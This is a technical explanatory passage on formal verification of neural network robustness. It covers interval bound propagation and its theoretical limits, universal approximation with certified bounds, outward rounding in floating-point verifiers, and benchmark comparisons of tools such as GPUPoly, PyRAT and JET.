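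Standard zonotopes can be too loose. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the error from storing a network's numbers with fewer digits. Averaged over 150 experiments, standard zonotopes gave a bound of 361.1 in 0.002 seconds. Constrained zonotopes, which add equations between the symbols, lowered the bound to 230.0 but took 0.382 seconds. A competing method, DRA-Sym, reached 145.3 in 0.564 seconds. When the input region was small, however, constrained zonotopes were both tighter and faster than DRA-Sym.

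The number of inputs also affects how wide the bounds are. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) trains networks whose built-in monotonicity yields bounds directly, much as the slopes did for y in the small example. With 100 inputs, zonotope bounds on these networks became extremely wide, while the direct bounds stayed much tighter. The networks must be trained for this purpose, so the method doesn't help with an existing network.

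### Training a network to suit its bounds

Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that training can make even plain IBP bounds tight. For each training image, their method computes IBP bounds on the class scores and forms the worst case from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. Training minimizes a weighted mixture of the usual error and the error on these worst-case scores. It starts with only the usual error and a perturbation of zero, then slowly increases the weight of the worst-case error and the perturbation size. The results were worse without the slow increase in perturbation size.

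A much slower solver based on mixed-integer programming was also run on the trained networks to measure how much IBP still lost. It can treat the two cases of each undecided ReLU separately, as in the hand calculation of the true range. If it did not finish an image within ten minutes, a weaker method took over. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method failed to prove robust. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

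| Images | Largest change per pixel | Not proved by IBP | Not proved by the slower solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

In most rows the difference is below one percentage point. These networks have weights for which the impossible combinations of neuron values loosen the bounds only slightly, which explains why the gap in the 2024 comparison was smaller after IBP training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent leading methods for training networks with provable robustness.

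Training for tight bounds can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on IBP bounds for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. The ordinary network misclassified 48.84% of the unaltered images and the IBP-trained one 84.04%, but they could use IBP to prove the second network robust on 6.13% of the images.

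## A three-point dataset that intervals cannot fully certify

IBP can come within a percentage point of a much slower solver on a network trained for IBP. However, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that some classification tasks have a robust solution but no network on which IBP can prove all of the robustness. Their proof uses a dataset of three points on a line.

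The points are −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, 1 and −1. A network for this dataset has one input and one output, and the sign of the output is the predicted label.

Let d be half the smallest distance between two data points, so d = 1 here. A network is completely robust if, for every data point and every radius ε < d, its output has the sign of the point's label at all inputs within ε of the point. It is completely provably robust if IBP also proves this, meaning that the output interval computed for each such set of inputs contains only numbers of the right sign. The paper's definition includes a factor ν and requires only radii below νd, and the impossibility result concerns ν = 1. In that case, a completely robust network for the three points must have negative output between −3 and −1, positive output between −1 and 1, and negative output between 1 and 3.

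Complete robustness is easy to achieve if IBP does not have to prove it. The function 1 − |x| has the right signs, and a network with two hidden neurons computes it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the box [−t, t], however, IBP bounds each ReLU by [0, t] and the output by [1 − 2t, 1]. The lower bound is positive only for t < ½, so IBP proves robustness around 0 only up to half the true radius.

A steeper network does better. For any k ≥ 1, let

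f(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − 1 + 1/k) − k·ReLU(−x − 1 + 1/k),

which for k = 1 is the network above. Its output is still 0 at −1 and 1 and has the right sign everywhere else between −3 and 3. Both ReLUs are now 0 until x comes within 1/k of −1 or 1, and IBP proves every radius below 1 − 1/(2k) around the middle point. With k = 10 it reaches 0.95 and with k = 100 it reaches 0.995. Around the outer points only one ReLU is active, so IBP is exact there. Yet no value of k gives the full radius of 1, and according to the theorem neither does any other feed-forward ReLU network, however deep or wide, including convolutional and residual ones.

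### Why every network fails

A completely robust network's output is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right. The output is continuous, so it must be 0 at −1 and, for the same reason, at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network gives several points the same output, IBP's bound for some box strictly inside the smallest box around those points includes that output. Their proof covers any number of input dimensions, but a shorter argument is enough for one.

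We write the network as a list of elementary steps, as in the proof of the inclusion property. For each step, let p be its value at the input −1 and q its value at the input 1. We call (1 − λ)p + λq an inner value of the step for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. If p and q differ, the inner values are the numbers strictly between them, and if p = q, the only inner value is p. We claim that, for any given inner value of any step, the interval IBP computes for that step on [−t, t] contains the value once t < 1 is close enough to 1.

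1. For the input, p = −1 and q = 1. Any number strictly between them lies in [−t, t] for some t < 1. For a constant, the claim is immediate.
2. Multiplying by a weight multiplies p, q and every inner value by that weight, and IBP does the same to the interval.
3. An inner value of a sum is the sum of two inner values with the same λ, one from each operand. Both operand intervals contain theirs for t close enough to 1, so the sum interval contains the total.
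4. For a ReLU whose p and q are both at most 0, the only inner value of the output is 0. The operand's interval contains a number that is at most 0, and ReLU turns it into 0. If p and q are both at least 0, ReLU changes none of the inner values. If one is negative and the other positive, each inner value of the output is a positive number strictly between p and q. The operand's interval contains it, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.

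A network has finitely many steps, and widening the input box never shrinks a later interval, so a single t < 1 works for all the inner values used in the argument. At the output, p = q = 0. The IBP bound for [−t, t] therefore contains 0, but a complete proof requires a bound with only positive numbers.

IBP loses information in the third step. In 1 − |x|, one ReLU rises as the other falls, but IBP bounds them separately and so allows both to be large at once. Splitting [−t, t] at 0 gives [1 − t, 1] on each half, which proves robustness for every t < 1, so the theorem limits a single IBP pass but not branch and bound. The theorem also depends on the activation function. If the network could use |x| as one elementary operation, a single pass would give the exact range. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems do not carry over to such functions, although in preliminary experiments, replacing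 ReLU with these functions made neither training nor proofs easier.

With only one hidden layer, IBP can fail even at radii well below d. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, give them alternating labels and require an output of exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, they prove that IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer as robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points, which is nine points for a radius of ½ and 25 for a radius of 0.1. Each time the output changes direction, some neuron must add slope, and IBP sums the absolute slopes of all active neurons even where they cancel in the output. One hidden layer is enough for a completely robust classifier on any finite set of points on a line if its robustness doesn't have to be provable with IBP.

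### Approximating every range

Two years earlier, a theorem had pointed the other way. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, considered a continuous function g on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0. They proved that there is a ReLU network N with the following property. If g ranges over [l, u] on a box B, and N♯(B) is the IBP bound for N on that box, then

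[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

and this holds for every box B in the region. The older universal approximation theorem is the special case in which every box is a single point. It guarantees a network close to g but not useful interval bounds, because these depend on how the network computes its values. The function that falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1 and is constant outside that range has many ReLU networks. On the box [0, 2], ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) gives the exact range [0, 1], while 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) gives [−1, 2].

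The construction cuts the range of g into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a subnetwork outputs 1 where g is above the slice and 0 where g is below it. N multiplies each output by δ/2 and adds the results to the minimum of g. The subnetworks clip their outputs so that their interval bounds stay within [0, 1]. On a box where g ranges over [l, u], the subnetworks for slices well below l have the interval [1, 1], and those for slices well above u have [0, 0]. Between l and u, an interval of [0, 1] adds no error because g takes values across those slices. Only the two slices nearest to l and the two nearest to u can loosen or shift the bounds, which limits the error at each end to δ. For g(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2] with δ = 1.6, Baader and colleagues use five slices. On [−1, 1], where the true range is [−2, 2], the network's IBP bound is [−2, 1.2].

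Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to "squashable" activation functions. A function is squashable if it levels off at different heights on the far left and far right without ever decreasing, or if a small network can build such a function from it. Sigmoid and tanh level off by themselves, and ReLU can be composed into ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there.

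### Why both theorems hold

In the approximation theorem, the tolerance is fixed first, and the network can depend on it. The impossibility theorem rules out a single network that works at every radius below d, however close to d. The output of a robust network approaches 0 near −1 and 1, so as the radius approaches d, a bound with any fixed error eventually includes values of the wrong sign.

Suppose the target is 1 − |x| and δ = 0.01. On [−t, t] the target ranges over [1 − t, 1], so the lower IBP bound is at least 0.99 − t, which is positive for every t < 0.99. The outer points give the same limit. A smaller δ gives a different network with a larger proved radius, as a larger k did above, but the proved radius of each network is still less than 1.

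The impossibility theorem does not apply if the task requires only a fixed radius below d. For a radius of 0.9 on the three points, k = 10 is enough. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues show more generally that if a classification task has a suitably robust solution, there is also a network that makes the same classifications and that IBP can prove robust.

Neither proof gives a practical way to build such a network. Each subnetwork must recognise boxes of many sizes, and the construction includes a separate part for each fine-grid box on which g lies above the slice. An axis with ten cells has 55 intervals between grid points, so there are up to 3,025 boxes for two inputs and about 500 million for five.

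Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues also show that no fast method can turn every network into one with tight IBP bounds unless all NP problems have fast algorithms, which most computer scientists doubt. Suppose a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to find its minimum and maximum to within δ. If δ ≥ ½, the answer [½, ½] is always good enough, but for any smaller δ the problem is NP-hard, because networks can encode logical formulas. With a step function as activation and inputs X and Y equal to 0 or 1, "X and Y" is the step of X + Y − 1.5, "X or Y" is the step of X + Y − 0.5, and "not X" is 1 − X. The maximum of the resulting network is 1 if some assignment makes the formula true and 0 if none does. Squashable functions approximate a step closely enough to preserve this gap. A fast method for building networks with tight IBP bounds would therefore solve the NP-hard problem,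 since one interval pass through the new network would give the range.

### The floating-point version

These theorems assume real numbers, and their constructions can fail in floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* points to a subnetwork in the 2019 proof that computes the smaller of two numbers x and y from ReLUs of x + y and x − y. In binary32, with x = 1 and y = 2⁻³⁰, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so the subnetwork returns 0 instead of 2⁻³⁰.

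The 2025 paper proves a new version in which the network and its intervals both use floating-point arithmetic. Every operation rounds to nearest, and each sum runs from left to right. The interval endpoints also round to nearest, because the intervals only have to contain the rounded results, not the exact ones. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the number format needs at least five exponent bits and three stored significand bits, which all the common formats have.

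The activation function must meet three conditions:

- It outputs exactly 0 at one input and a number of moderate size at another, and between these two inputs its values stay between the two outputs. "Moderate" means a magnitude from roughly 2⁻²⁵ to 5/4 in binary32.
- There are two neighbouring floating-point numbers at which its values differ, with no value to their left crossing the first and no value to their right crossing the second.
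- From those two numbers outwards, it does not change so steeply that a finite input could produce an infinite output.

Correctly rounded versions of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU and several other common functions satisfy all three.

The conclusion is stronger than in the real-number theorem. The target can be any function, continuous or not, once its values are rounded to the format. The interval bounds are also exact, with no tolerance. For every box of floating-point inputs, they run from the smallest to the largest value of the rounded target over that box. This is possible because there are only finitely many inputs and boxes to fit.

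The three-point obstacle also disappears in floating-point arithmetic. Dividing the dataset by 4 fits it to the input range and gives the points −½, 0 and ½, with d = ¼. The target is 1 for |x| < ¼ and −1 otherwise. No ReLU network on real numbers can compute this target, because it jumps at ±¼. In binary32, the largest number below ¼ is ¼ − 2⁻²⁶, so a network only has to output 1 there and −1 at ¼. By the theorem, some ReLU network does this with exact interval bounds and is completely provably robust for its floating-point inputs.

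The theorem holds even when the activation function is just the identity. On real numbers such a network is affine and can't approximate a curve. In binary32, however, adding 2²⁴ to a number and subtracting it again turns 1 into 0 and 1.5 into 2, so rounding produces a step function. The paper uses this to show that additions, multiplications and constants alone can reproduce any floating-point program that always halts and takes finite inputs, provided its outputs are never undefined (they may be infinite). Floating point can also be a disadvantage. An activation function that is constant across the representable range and changes only beyond it satisfies the real-number theorem, but a computer can never reach the part where it changes.

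The proof builds enormous networks by summing one subnetwork for each floating-point level from 0 to the target's maximum. Each subnetwork has a part for every box of inputs on which the target reaches that level. A target with values from 0 to 1 in binary32 needs about 1.07 billion subnetworks. A single input between −1 and 1 has about 2.1 billion possible values, and so more than 2 × 10¹⁸ intervals. Much smaller networks may exist for a particular task, but the theorem gives no estimate of their size. The theorem also assumes that the target function is known, whereas training uses only examples and adjusts the weights step by step.

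### Training on the bounds

IBP training doesn't use these constructions. For an input with correct class y, the mixture of ordinary and worst-case error that Gowal and colleagues minimise is

L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y),

where z is the list of ordinary class scores, ẑ is the list of worst-case scores from the IBP bounds, and κ sets the share of the ordinary error. The function ℓ is the usual cross-entropy error, which is small when the correct score is far above the others. The program can calculate how each weight affects the bounds and adjust it by gradient descent, as in ordinary training.

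With one output and labels ±1, the error is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the output times the label. At the middle of the three points, the networks with k = 1 and k = 10 both output 1, so they have the same ordinary error of 0.31. For a radius of 0.9, IBP bounds the output by [−0.8, 1] for k = 1 and [1, 1] for k = 10. The worst-case errors are therefore 1.17 and 0.31, so the second term favours the network with k = 10, which IBP can prove robust.

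On real data, provably robust networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. Baader and colleagues report that, for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the 2018 IBP-trained network that was provably robust on about 32% of the images classified only 49.49% correctly. Ordinary networks exceeded 95% accuracy at the time. Using a leaderboard consulted in May 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* reports accuracies above 99% for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and below 63% for the best provably robust ones. The 63% figure can't be compared directly with those from 2018, because it covers every method of provable training, not just IBP, and such results depend heavily on the permitted change.

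Mirman and colleagues take their impossibility theorem to explain this gap. That seems too strong, because CIFAR-10 tests use a fixed radius. If images of different classes are more than twice that radius apart, the theorem for networks of any depth does not rule out a fully provable classifier. Baader and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their own theorem, which is that if training fails to find a network that is both accurate and provable, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed to find the right weights. This fits a fixed radius better, but it assumes that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the task, and the network the theorem guarantees could be far too large to train.

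## Verifiers that round outwards

A verifier has to store every endpoint in a fixed number of digits, and ordinary rounding can move an endpoint inwards. Suppose a program keeps three decimal digits and rounds to nearest. One third lies between 0.333 and 0.334, but the program stores both endpoints as 0.333. Multiplying by three gives [0.999, 0.999], which excludes the true product, 1, so the program would wrongly conclude that three times a third is less than 1.

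With outward rounding, the program stores one third as [0.333, 0.334]. Three times this interval is [0.999, 1.002]. The lower endpoint fits in three digits, but the upper one does not. Neighbouring three-digit numbers just above 1 are 0.01 apart, so the program rounds the upper endpoint up to 1.01. The stored interval, [0.999, 1.01], is nearly four times as wide as [0.999, 1.002], but it contains the true value, 1.

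Errors like the first one have led to false proofs about real networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images for which a verifier that ignores rounding had certified the network as robust, although the deployed network classified another image within the permitted distance differently.

### Why the inclusion property survives

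Let ▽r be the largest storable number no greater than r, and △r the smallest storable number no less than r, counting −∞ and +∞ as storable. When the exact interval rule for a step gives [c, d], the program stores [▽c, △d], which contains [c, d] because ▽c ≤ c and d ≤ △d. The induction for exact intervals still holds when a program replaces any interval with a larger one, so the final intervals contain every output of the real-arithmetic network. This argument does not establish whether they also contain the outputs of a deployed network that adds in a different order.

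A neuron's weighted sum takes many steps, one for each product and one for each addition, and the program has to round after each. To multiply two intervals, it rounds the four endpoint products down and takes the smallest as the lower bound, then rounds them up and takes the largest as the upper bound. ReLU, the maximum and a change of sign need no rounding, because their results can be stored exactly.

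A weight stored in binary32 is exact, but 0.1 is not a binary32 number, so a program must also round a box with radius 0.1 outwards before the calculation starts. If an endpoint exceeds the largest storable number, it becomes infinite, and the bound is still sound but no longer limits the output.

Rounding outwards adds one matrix multiplication to IBP in midpoint form. The program can round the midpoint m of an interval [l, u] in either direction, as long as it then rounds the radius r up to at least the larger of u − m and m − l. For an affine layer, it computes Wm + b twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, and computes |W|r once, rounding up. It then subtracts |W|r from the lower result, rounding down, and adds it to the upper result, rounding up, so the computed interval contains the exact one.

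Outward rounding usually widens the intervals only slightly. For a neuron with 784 inputs, it moves each endpoint by at most about 0.01% of the sum of the terms' largest absolute values in binary32, and by about two parts in ten trillion in binary64. Later layers widen this excess along with the rest of the interval. If each layer widens the intervals by a factor of 8, as in the example of random rotations with 100 neurons per layer, five layers increase the binary32 excess from 0.01% to roughly 300%, and the binary64 excess to a few billionths.

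### Two ways to round outwards

Processors that follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, can round down or up as well as to nearest. A program can round down to compute the lower endpoints, then switch to rounding up for the upper ones. This gives the tightest endpoints that the number format allows, but frequent switching is slow. Rounding r down is the same as rounding −r up and changing the sign, so a program that stores the negative of every lower endpoint can avoid some of the switching by leaving the processor in the upward mode.

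The other way is to leave the processor rounding to nearest, then move each lower endpoint down to the next storable number and each upper endpoint up to the next one. This is safe because the exact result of an operation always lies between the two storable numbers on either side of the rounded result. If it lay beyond one of them, that number would have been closer, and the processor would have returned it instead.

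The second way is looser, because it moves an endpoint even when the result was exact. In three-digit decimals, one third rounds to 0.333 and becomes [0.332, 0.334]. Multiplying by three gives endpoints of 0.996 and 1.002. These round to 0.996 and 1.00, then move outwards to 0.995 and 1.01. The first way gave a lower endpoint of 0.999.

### Matrix libraries and GPUPoly

Programs normally pass a network's matrix multiplications to an optimised library, which rounds every intermediate sum to nearest and returns a single number for each entry of the result. Moving that result to the adjacent floating-point number afterwards does not cover the rounding errors accumulated in the sum.

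If a library computes 1 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 in three-digit arithmetic, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, so the library returns 1.00. The exact sum is 1.012, so even the next number up, 1.01, is too low to be an upper endpoint. Rounding up after every addition gives 1.01, 1.02 and then 1.03, which is a safe upper endpoint. A verifier therefore needs either its own multiplication routine or a separately proved allowance for the error of the whole sum.

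Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, wrote such a routine for GPUPoly, a verifier that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). GPUPoly uses an earlier method, DeepPoly, which gives each neuron an interval, plus a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons. It then replaces those earlier neurons with their own linear bounds, layer by layer, until the bounds depend only on the inputs.

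In the small network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = h₁ − h₂, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1]. On this interval, the line through (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lies on or above the ReLU, so h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½. Substituting this bound into y gives y ≥ ½x₁ + (3/2)x₂ − ½, and the minimum of the right-hand side is −½. Affine arithmetic gave the same lower bound.

The coefficients of these lines are a new source of rounding error. If the difference had been in [−1, 2], the slope of the line would have been 2/3, which has no finite binary expansion. GPUPoly therefore stores the coefficients of its linear bounds as intervals with outward-rounded endpoints, so that each bound describes a set of lines that includes the exact one. Replacing one layer's neurons by their bounds then means multiplying a matrix of intervals by a matrix of weights. The standard libraries could not do this,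 so Müller and colleagues built the multiplication from a custom multiply-and-add step. They also move the terms of every sum outwards to the next storable number, because a deployed network may add them in a different order.

Müller and colleagues report that these precautions double the memory and more than double the floating-point operations. Even so, GPUPoly proved robustness on a 34-layer residual network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. On an MNIST network with 48,000 neurons, its median time per image was 0.54 milliseconds, while the existing CPU version of DeepPoly took 12 seconds. That version also controls rounding, so GPUPoly's speed comes from the GPU and from algorithms that skip zero entries and neurons whose sign is already known.

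The paper also compares GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, a GPU method that combines interval and linear bounds but does not control rounding. It runs both methods on every MNIST test image that the network classifies correctly. On an ordinarily trained network of 3,010 neurons, GPUPoly verified 7,291 of 9,844 images and CROWN-IBP verified none. GPUPoly took 9.06 milliseconds per image and CROWN-IBP took 0.13. On one of the networks trained for provable robustness, GPUPoly verified 9,338 of 9,820 images and CROWN-IBP verified 9,332. We can't tell from these times how much outward rounding slows GPUPoly, because it also computes tighter linear bounds.

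### CPU-only rounding: PyRAT and CAPD

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, can bound a network with boxes, zonotopes and several other shapes at once, and it intersects the results. Its sound mode uses the most pessimistic rounding for each operation (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). PyRAT controls rounding only when it runs on a CPU, and users can turn the sound mode off to save time.

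PyRAT cannot round outwards on a GPU because it runs there through PyTorch, a widely used neural network library that does not let a program change the rounding mode. PyRAT can therefore guarantee its bounds for the real-arithmetic network on a CPU but not on a GPU. GPUPoly does round outwards on a GPU, so the limit comes from PyTorch, not from GPUs in general.

To compare IBP with affine and doubleton arithmetic, Krukowski and colleagues moved the networks to C++ instead of using Python's libraries. They used CAPD, a library written by mathematicians for rigorous calculations with dynamical systems. CAPD provides intervals with controlled rounding, so their tighter affine bounds are also safe against rounding errors. They did not measure how much time the rounding added. GPUPoly had dealt with rounding errors three years earlier, although Krukowski and colleagues described their approach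 as the first to do so, to their knowledge.

### Intervals with as many digits as needed

A program can also use endpoints with an adjustable number of digits. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, use MPFI, a library for interval arithmetic of any precision. MPFI's endpoints are dyadic fractions, meaning fractions whose denominator is a power of two, and it rounds them outwards to the number of digits the user sets. With ten decimal digits, for example, it encloses the number e in [2.718281828, 2.718281829]. More digits give a narrower interval, whereas exact fractions would remove the rounding in additions and multiplications.

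Their program, lipDT, computes an interval that contains a network's Lipschitz constant on a box, the smallest L for which the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. For a ReLU network whose inputs can each change by a limited amount, L is the largest value on the box of the sum of the output's absolute slopes with respect to each input. Zhou and colleagues tested the program on the first output of a random network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. They centred a box of radius 10⁻⁷ on the point where both hidden neurons switch between zero and positive output.

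The program gave 0.3227 for the Lipschitz constant, with lower and upper endpoints that agree in all printed digits. Three other programs, ZLip, lipMIP and FastLip, use methods that are sound in exact arithmetic but run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. All three returned 0.0411, about 87% too low.

From the network's published weights, the slopes of the output are about 0.2068 and −0.1159 when only the first hidden neuron is active, and their absolute values add up to 0.3227. When both neurons are active, the second cancels most of each slope and leaves 0.0126 and −0.0285, whose absolute values add up to 0.0411. So the three programs returned the value for a box in which both neurons are always active, and missed the part of the box where only the first is active.

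Rounding can easily erase such a small box. Its centre has coordinates of about −4.8 and −7.4, where neighbouring binary32 numbers are almost 5·10⁻⁷ apart, more than twice the width of the box. As Zhou and colleagues enlarged the box, the three programs' results improved until they matched lipDT's.

On a more ordinary problem, a digit classifier with 784 inputs and a radius of 0.001, the three programs underestimated the Lipschitz constant by less than one part in ten million. They took between 0.9 and 33 milliseconds, while the C++ version of lipDT took 164 milliseconds and a Python version with fixed-precision intervals took 2.4 seconds. The Python version is the fairer comparison, since the other programs are also written in Python. lipDT needed no splitting here. Splitting would have been impractical with 784 inputs, because lipDT halves every input at once and Zhou and colleagues consider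 about ten inputs the practical limit for that.

### Handing the bounds to an optimiser

A single pass of interval or linear bounds often ends in "unknown". Many verifiers then pass the problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The interval bounds become part of the constraints. For a ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output h, a usual form is

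h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. If a = 1, the constraints force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. The solver searches through the combinations of zeros and ones for the lowest possible score difference.

Outward rounding guarantees that l and u are safe, but the solver that uses them can still introduce errors, because solvers of this kind normally work in floating-point numbers with ordinary rounding. Suppose the true lowest score difference is −0.0000003 and the solver returns +0.0000001. The verifier then declares the network robust, although a violating input exists. Rounding can also make a constraint appear impossible to satisfy, so that the solver discards a combination containing a violating input. Jia and Rinard mention solvers that give exact or conservative results, but these were slow, and at the time nobody had applied them to neural networks.

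*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, by Tsao and Talbot, compares the commercial solver Gurobi with IBEX, which uses outward-rounded intervals, on a system of six equations with sines and cosines in six unknown angles. IBEX returned 16 boxes, each guaranteed to contain a solution. Gurobi returned one point, and three of its six coordinates lay outside the ranges of the closest IBEX box. The discrepancies are only a few hundred-trillionths, and the problem has nothing to do with neural networks. The example shows that Gurobi's answers carry no guarantee, but not how often such errors would change a verifier's verdict.

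PyRAT has a way to use an optimiser without trusting it. When it adds constraints to a zonotope, it has to find the minimum of an expression β + α₁e₁ + … + αₘeₘ, where each symbol eⱼ lies between −1 and 1 and the symbols also satisfy constraints of the form Aₖ₁e₁ + … + Aₖₘeₘ + bₖ ≥ 0. For any list of multipliers λₖ ≥ 0, the number

β − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|

is a valid lower bound. To see why, subtract λₖ times the left side of each constraint from the expression. Wherever the constraints hold, this can only lower the value. What remains is a plain affine expression in the symbols, whose minimum over all values between −1 and 1 is the formula above.

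For example, let the expression be e₁ + e₂, with the constraint e₁ + e₂ + 1 ≥ 0. The true minimum is −1. The formula gives −1 for λ = 1, −1.1 for λ = 0.9, −1.6 for λ = 1.2 and −2 for λ = 0. All four bounds are sound, and the choice of λ affects only how tight the bound is. Lemesle and colleagues can therefore search for good multipliers with the same fast, inexact methods used to train networks, and only the final evaluation of the formula has to round downwards.

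### JET: intervals in both directions

JET, which Tsao and Talbot presented in July 2026, does not use such an optimiser. It combines outward-rounded intervals with a search and runs on CPUs and GPUs. It treats verification as a constraint problem in which every input, neuron and output is a variable with an interval, and every operation in the network is a constraint between variables. JET adds the negation of the property as another constraint, then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If there are none, the property holds.

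For a constraint such as x = y + z, JET intersects the interval of x with that of y + z, the interval of y with that of x − z, and the interval of z with that of x − y. Bounds can therefore propagate both forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. JET rounds outwards in all of these operations, so it never removes a value that belongs to a solution.

The small network shows what the backward steps add. To prove that y > −½, we assume y ≤ −½ and look for a contradiction:

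1. The forward pass gives h₁ in [0, 2], h₂ in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 2]. The assumption cuts y to [−1, −½].
2. Since h₁ = y + h₂, h₁ is at most −½ + 1 = ½. Since h₂ = h₁ − y, h₂ is at least 0 + ½ = ½.
3. Going backwards through the ReLUs, x₁ + x₂ is at most ½ and x₁ − x₂ is at least ½.
4. The sum allows x₁ to be at most ½, because x₂ is not negative. The difference requires x₁ to be at least ½, for the same reason. So x₁ = ½, and the sum leaves only x₂ = 0.
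5. The next forward pass gives h₁ = h₂ = ½ and y = 0, which contradicts y ≤ −½.

IBP gave only y ≥ −1 on this box and would need to split it into three strips to prove y > −½. The steps above prove this without splitting, and one more round would prove y > −¼.

If propagation leaves some values in every interval, JET continues with branch and bound. Like ReluVal, it tests the midpoint of each box for a real violation, but it always halves the widest input interval. It splits only the inputs, because they determine every other value in the network. A box that has shrunk to a width of 10⁻⁶ without a result goes onto a list of unknown boxes. JET reports that the property holds only if it has eliminated every box and this list is empty.

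For the GPU, JET extends Turbo, an earlier solver for problems with whole-number variables. It breaks every constraint into small ones with three variables each, a uniform shape that suits a GPU because it runs the same instruction on many pieces of data at once. The drawback is that this produces a very large number of constraints. Connecting two layers of 500 neurons takes 250,000 weights, and each weight needs a product and an addition, so one layer becomes about half a million small constraints with as many intermediate variables. Each intermediate variable also gets its own interval, with no record of how it depends on the others.

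### JET on the SAT-ReLU benchmark

Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark from the 2025 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. Each network in the benchmark has one hidden layer. The benchmark's 100 problems have known answers, with a violating input in half of them and none in the other half. Tsao and Talbot chose three small, three medium and three large problems, and gave every verifier five minutes per problem on two 14-core CPUs or a V100 GPU, the same GPU model that GPUPoly had used.

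Many verifiers first look for a violating input by trial and error. Tsao and Talbot turned off these searches because a quick counterexample would have bypassed the part of the program they wanted to test.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| αβ-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU (sound mode) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
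| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs, and they occurred on two of the small problems. αβ-CROWN, which won the competition every year from 2021 to 2024, declared the property true for the first small problem on both the CPU and the GPU, and for the third on the CPU only. PyRAT's GPU version made the same mistake on both problems. For each problem, NeuralSAT, Marabou and JET found an input that violates the property.

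In the competition, αβ-CROWN had answered the whole benchmark without a mistake, using its search for counterexamples and a mixed-integer solver. When the search finds a violating input first, the verifier reports it before an unsound proof procedure can wrongly conclude that none exists. A good competition record is therefore weak evidence that the proof procedure alone is sound.

Tsao and Talbot take the wrong answers as evidence of unsafe rounding. This is plausible but not established, because they did not rerun αβ-CROWN with outward rounding, and a programming error could produce the same result. PyRAT comes closest to a controlled comparison, since only its CPU version rounds outwards, but that version ran out of time on both problems that the GPU version got wrong. Tsao and Talbot attribute this slowness to frequent switching of the rounding mode.

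JET solved only two of the nine problems, both small, and its GPU version solved no more than its CPU version. In both cases it found a violating input, which anyone can check by running the network. Outward rounding helps JET find such inputs by preventing it from discarding the regions that contain them, but its main purpose is to make proofs trustworthy, and JET completed no proofs in this test. The property in the second small problem is true, and NeuralSAT and both versions of PyRAT proved it, but JET ran out of time.

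Tsao and Talbot say the likely causes are the growing number of three-variable constraints and the looseness of plain intervals. They plan to break up affine layers differently and to replace intervals with shapes such as zonotopes, which record how neurons depend on each other.

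## One neuron computed in exact fractions

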